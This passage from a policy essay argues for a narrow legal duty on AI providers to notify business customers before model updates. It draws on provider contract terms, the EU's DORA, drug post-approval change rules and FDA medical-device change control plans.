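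Lawmakers could instead limit the duty to regulated sectors such as banking and medicine. Regulators in those sectors already inspect the companies and know how much harm a software error can do. Businesses have little need for a legal duty when errors are minor, such as a shop's chatbot giving the wrong opening hours. The FDA's suggested master file for models is a voluntary version of this idea.

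People who favour contracts would leave notice to the market. A medical company could pay to keep both versions available for six months, and the shop could buy a cheaper service with no overlap. Competition has already produced some stability. DeepSeek kept V4 Pro running because customers wanted it, and Anthropic gave its newer models fixed IDs. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist legal thresholds, which would raise their costs, expose them to audits and reduce their freedom to make changes. In a contract, the provider and the customer can agree a price for limiting that freedom.

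The lightest approach would impose no duty on providers and rely on deployers' own tests. Tests can catch faults that the provider doesn't know about, such as the three bugs that affected Claude in 2025. Deployers who expected a warning before every change might also test less often.

### What customers get without negotiating

OpenAI's standard documents are useful evidence on whether small deployers can rely on contracts. The table combines its May 2025 services agreement with its *Data processing addendum*, which covers customers' personal data. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that a newer services agreement took effect on 1 January 2026.

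| What changes | Notice to the customer | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI adds a subcontractor that handles personal data | Notice of the change | Object within 30 days and, if the two sides find no solution, leave with a refund of prepaid fees |
| OpenAI changes a listed price | 14 days from posting | No specific right |
| An update "materially reduces" what the service can do | An email, with no set lead time | Decide within five business days whether to leave, then give 30 days' written notice |
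| Any other update | None promised | No specific right |

These terms set a fixed notice period for price changes but not for changes in how the model reads payslips. If an update raised the bank's overall accuracy but broke some applications that used to work, OpenAI could reasonably say that it had not reduced the service's functionality, and send no email. If it did send one, the bank would have five business days to decide whether to leave, but its tests take about eight weeks. Leaving could also be expensive, because a customer immediately owed any unpaid part of its minimum spending commitment unless it ended the agreement "for cause", and it isn't clear that an unwelcome update would count as cause.

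OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which the company updated on 13 November, do not promise notice before a model changes. They state that OpenAI's services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and make customers responsible for following the law in any medical use. Anthropic promises an email when it updates its commercial terms or usage policy, but that promise does not cover changes to its models.

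Large customers can negotiate, but they apparently start from the same terms. Carahsoft, which resells technology to US government agencies, has published a copy of OpenAI's customer agreement, and it contains the same clause on updates. An agency could still have won better terms in a separate order that isn't public.

The clause on subcontractors in OpenAI's standard addendum suggests that a law can protect customers too small to negotiate. Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to announce new subcontractors and let the customer object, unless the customer approves each one individually. Even a two-person start-up gets this protection from OpenAI without asking. OpenAI might have offered it without the law, but deployers have at least as much reason to care about a model's behaviour as about subcontractors,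 and bargaining has not put a comparable clause on model updates into the standard terms.

### A law that makes banks ask

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) combines regulation with contracts. Since January 2025 it has required banks, insurers and other financial companies to manage the risks from their technology suppliers, and it specifies some of the terms that their contracts with those suppliers must contain.

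Article 30 requires extra terms in contracts that support a "critical or important" function. The supplier must report any development that might materially affect its ability to provide the service at the agreed level. The contract must also set notice periods, let the bank inspect and audit the supplier, and include a transition period when the service ends.

Whether this covers a model update depends on what the bank and the provider agreed. If they agreed only on 99.9% availability, a new image encoder that misreads payslips would not affect the agreed level. If they also agreed that the model must return valid JSON and correctly read at least 90% of a set of invented payslips, the provider would have to report an update that threatened either requirement. A bank can therefore already use DORA to ask for something close to tiered notice if the document checker supports a critical or important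 function, as it might in a bank that depends on mortgages.

DORA puts the duty to obtain these terms on the bank, so a provider can refuse them if it is willing to lose the sale. A provider would hesitate to lose a large bank, but a small lender might find that no frontier provider will change its standard contract. The law asks both sides to consider using standard clauses written by public authorities. A standard clause on model updates would save small lenders from having to negotiate their own. It wouldn't help the shop, because DORA doesn't cover it.

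### What pinning leaves for a law to do

A law could add to what pinning offers, because pinning does not keep a model completely stable. Not every provider documents a snapshot that customers can pin, and new filters or routers can affect even a pinned model. Hosts can also override a customer's choice of version. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of Groq, which runs Meta's Llama models for customers and automatically redirects requests for older model names to newer variants.

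Pinning also ends when the provider retires the snapshot, and a provider can break its own retirement policy more easily than a law. OpenAI gave users of GPT-4o three months' notice, although it had promised six in its policy.

A law could require less notice from providers that keep model versions stable. If a provider kept a snapshot's weights, system prompt and settings fixed for a year, it would have to notify customers using that snapshot only about its retirement and about changes to shared parts, such as safety classifiers. Customers who chose an alias have accepted that the model will change, so two weeks' warning might be enough for them. Providers would then have a reason to offer stable versions, and fewer customers would receive notices that did not concern them.

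### Effects the provider cannot see

A provider might object that it cannot warn a bank about effects on documents it has never seen. But deployers lack information too. Williams and colleagues point out that a business that modifies somebody else's model may not know enough about that model to find the risks itself.

*Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that illustrates how far results can differ between users. The researchers trained each model to spot a collapsed lung on chest X-rays from one of three American hospitals. They then retrained it on 5,000 X-rays from another hospital and tested it on X-rays from both. They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random X-ray showing a collapsed lung above a random one that doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

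A model trained at a hospital in Maryland scored 0.645 on X-rays from Boston. Retraining on Boston X-rays raised that score to 0.883 but lowered the model's score on Maryland X-rays from 0.835 to 0.691. All six pairings of hospitals followed this pattern. On average, retraining raised the score at the new hospital by 0.075 and lowered it at the original one by 0.176.

A developer that looked only at the Boston results would have announced a great improvement. But if it had also told customers that it had retrained the model on Boston X-rays, the Maryland hospital would have known to test the new version before using it. A notice can therefore be useful even when the provider cannot predict the update's effects, as long as the provider accurately describes what it changed and measured.

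The loss may be larger or smaller in other systems. Wu and colleagues retrained only on the new hospital's X-rays, and mixing in some of the old X-rays might have preserved more of the original performance. They also used an image classifier far smaller and simpler than a frontier model.

### What the drug rules cost

The best evidence that change rules can slow improvements comes from medicine. *Approaches to Design an Efficient, Predictable Global Post-approval Change Management System* (Vinther, Ramnarine and colleagues, 2024) reports figures from 18 large drug companies, whose quality chiefs want regulators to simplify the system. Between 2019 and 2021 the companies received 146,550 approvals for changes to their products, counting each change once for every country that approved it. Regulators took more than six months to grant 28% of them.

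Getting a change approved in every country usually takes three to five years. Until the last regulator agrees, the company may have to make the old version for some countries and the new one for others. Vinther and colleagues say this complexity discourages companies from improving their processes and adds to the risk of shortages. One of them recalls a year in which a company made 83 batches of a vaccine in 55 variations.

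While regulators and industry were still negotiating the ICH Q12 guideline, Citeline's *ICH Q12 Experts Develop Four-Tier Scheme For Harmonizing Post-Approval Changes* reported that manufacturers had long complained about managing these variations. ICH wrote Q12 to make changes "more predictable and efficient". By July 2025, however, only three ICH countries had fully implemented it, according to a consultant interviewed in Pharmaceutical Technology's *ICH Q12 and Post-Approval Changes* (2025).

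These delays come from waiting for permission. Vinther and colleagues left out changes that a company could make without prior approval, because the company could decide when to make them. A duty to notify deployers would not make AI providers wait for a regulator's approval. Notice periods can also run at the same time. If a provider announces 20 classifier changes two weeks ahead, each is delayed by two weeks, whereas 20 applications to a busy regulator can delay one another.

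The US record also includes lighter tiers, which created a different problem because they did not reduce the number of filings. The Gold Sheet, a trade publication on drug manufacturing, reported on a 2007 meeting at which drug companies asked FDA to relax section 314.70. Between 1999 and 2004, the share of manufacturing supplements that needed prior approval fell from about two-thirds to one-third, so companies could make more changes quickly, but the total number of supplements did not change. An FDA official said at the meeting, "We are inundated with supplements." In fiscal 2006, FDA's generics office received 4,678 of them, three-quarters in the two changes-being-effected tiers.

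Part of the cause was uncertainty about the tiers. Leo Lucisano of GlaxoSmithKline, who spoke for the American drug industry's trade association, said that companies usually choose the stricter tier when a case is unclear. He described a supplement about which FDA wrote back several months later that the change was low-risk and an entry in the annual report would have been enough. His company could have made the change months earlier if it had known.

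A legal duty would give AI providers an incentive to over-report to be safe, and their customers would have to read the extra notices. The law could reduce over-reporting by punishing concealment heavily and honest mistakes about tiers lightly. When a provider asked which tier a new type of change belonged in, the regulator could also publish its answer so that other providers did not have to guess.

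Duplicate paperwork would be easier to prevent than to remove. If California, New York and the EU each designed their own notice, a provider would have to describe the same update three times. The three jurisdictions could instead accept one machine-readable format and add only the questions their own laws required.

### AI medical devices that rarely changed

Wu and colleagues also examined records up to July 2023 for 416 FDA-regulated AI medical devices and found that companies had updated 101 of them at least once. Only six reported retraining a model on new data, which at the time generally required a new submission. The most common update, made to 55 devices, added a new task. For instance, one company extended a product that looked for broken wrists to cover ankles and elbows.

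This fits the view that heavy rules discourage companies from improving their models, but does not prove it, because Wu and colleagues had no similar devices outside the rules to compare. They mention other obstacles, including the price of new data and the small number of paying customers, and suspect that companies earn more by advertising new features than by improving old ones. The count may also miss some retraining. Companies reported model changes for another 22 devices without saying exactly what had changed, and the study identified updates through new FDA clearances, so it could not detect changes made without one.

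Most companies have not used predetermined change control plans, which let them make changes agreed in advance without a new submission. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). This low uptake suggests that new submissions are not the main obstacle. Dabek and colleagues conclude that companies face barriers nobody has yet identified.

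Use of these plans may be rising. FDA published its final guidance on them for AI software only in December 2024. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of which FDA had cleared in 2025.

The exact share of new devices with a plan is uncertain, but it is a minority on every count cited here. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. Those 28 and the 22 radiology devices from 2025 already total 50, more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found over three years. Inconsistent records may explain some of the difference. The radiology review found that FDA's database disagreed with its summaries of individual devices for nine of the 34.

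The plans also offer limited evidence of how companies notify users when nobody prescribes the method. About three-quarters described how the company would notify users of changes. Of those, 70% relied at least partly on revised labels or instructions, and only 30% on writing to users directly. A hospital could easily miss a changed line in a manual, so a notice duty for AI models should require providers to message customers directly.

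The device rules required much more than notice, so they are poor evidence of how much a notice duty would deter. Such a duty would still delay some useful changes. A provider can avoid the wait by offering a better model under a new name or using the emergency route for urgent fixes, but it often cannot offer old and new versions of a shared classifier side by side. If a new classifier wrongly blocked fewer passport photographs, every customer would wait two weeks for an improvement that almost all of them wanted. The regulator could let providers shorten the wait for types of change that had repeatedly caused no trouble.

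### A narrow duty with contracts on top

A narrow general duty to give notice seems better than relying on contracts or tests alone. OpenAI's standard terms gave small customers very little warning, and DORA helps only the financial companies it covers. Providers already know what they changed, so describing it should be a small burden compared with waiting for approval, as drug makers do. Medical companies, banks and others that need a longer overlap could get it through sector rules or pay for it in a contract.

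Nobody has measured the losses from unannounced updates, which is the main weakness of this argument. Without that evidence, lawmakers could not honestly promise that the benefits would exceed the costs. They could start by requiring the log and the advance notice, without an approval tier, and require a review after three years that uses deployers' reports of broken products and providers' records of delayed improvements. If most notices turned out to be useless, lawmakers should narrow the law.

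### Who would owe the notice

A training-compute threshold is a reasonable way to choose which companies the duty covers, though a poor way to grade their updates. The largest developers have the staff to write notices and the most customers to warn. Regulation can burden smaller companies disproportionately, as Williams and colleagues point out, so a start-up with one modest model and 20 customers could be exempt.

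Once a company is covered, the duty should apply to all the models it sells to businesses. The bank might use a small, cheap model to read payslips because it has thousands to process. That model could fall far below the threshold on its own, but an update to it could still break the checker.

For models on cloud platforms, whoever controls a change should be legally responsible for announcing it. The developer would have to announce new weights, and the host would have to announce changes to its own filters, numerical precision or retirement dates.

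Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, need a different rule. A bank that runs a downloaded copy on its own computers decides when that copy changes, so the developer has nothing to announce in advance. Abraham and Bucknall leave these models to future research. A limited duty might require the developer to give each release a distinct version label and publish a warning if it later discovers a serious flaw. The developer cannot install a fix on the bank's computers and often has no list of who downloaded the model, so a public warning may be all it can do. If the bank rents the same model from a host, the bank no longer controls the changes, and the host should owe it the ordinary notice.

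### Reports and penalties

Providers should send the notices to customers and copy a regulator on those about major and urgent changes. Minor changes can stay in the public log, where the regulator can look them up during an investigation. Sending every entry to the regulator could create the excessive paperwork that FDA officials complained about.

In the EU, the AI Office is the obvious body to receive notices because it already supervises providers of general-purpose models. The United States has no equivalent with powers over model updates. The Federal Trade Commission would be a plausible choice because the pending federal transparency bill would give it related work. Either body would need to pass relevant notices to banking and medical regulators, which know more about the consequences in their sectors. Deployers should be able to report suspected unannounced changes to the same body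 that receives the notices.

DORA already gives European financial supervisors some direct power over suppliers they designate as critical. Their first list, in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a designated company withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the supervisors can charge it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover a day for up to six months. A similar daily penalty would suit a provider that refused to give an investigator its internal change records, because the bill would grow until the provider complied.

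Penalties for hiding an update would have to be larger the harder it is to catch. If hiding a change saves a provider $2 million and the regulator catches one hidden change in ten, the fine has to exceed $20 million to make hiding changes unprofitable on average. Random audits of the provider's records would raise the chance of discovery and allow smaller fines. A provider that graded an update too low but logged it promptly should usually get a warning the first time.

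### Liability after a notice

A notice should move some responsibility to the deployer, but only for what the provider disclosed. If a provider warns that its new image encoder misreads some two-column forms, and a bank switches without testing and wrongly refuses several mortgages as a result, the bank should bear most of the blame. The provider should bear more if its tests had revealed the problem and it wrote only that "performance may vary".

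American drug law has a comparable rule. In most states, a drug maker that adequately warns the prescribing doctor has generally met its duty to warn the patient. A deployer is in a similar position to the doctor because it knows the particular use and can decide whether the model is still suitable. The comparison is weaker for small deployers. A doctor is trained to judge a warning, but the owner of a small shop may not know how to test a language model, so the provider's advice on what to retest matters more to the shop.

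Williams and colleagues discuss clarifying liability law as an alternative to new regulation of businesses that modify models. Lawsuits alone would probably give providers only a weak incentive to announce updates, because contracts can limit what a customer recovers. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement generally excluded liability for lost profits on both sides and normally capped total liability at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. If the bank had paid $200,000 in that period and an unannounced update cost it $3 million in compensation to applicants, it could recover at most $200,000.

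The cap did not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so a bank might avoid it by proving that the provider had deliberately hidden the update. But the bank would have to prove this in private arbitration, without the access to internal records that a regulator could demand. A law could prevent providers from capping their liability when they deliberately fail to give notice, and let customers rely on the regulator's findings instead of investigating for themselves.
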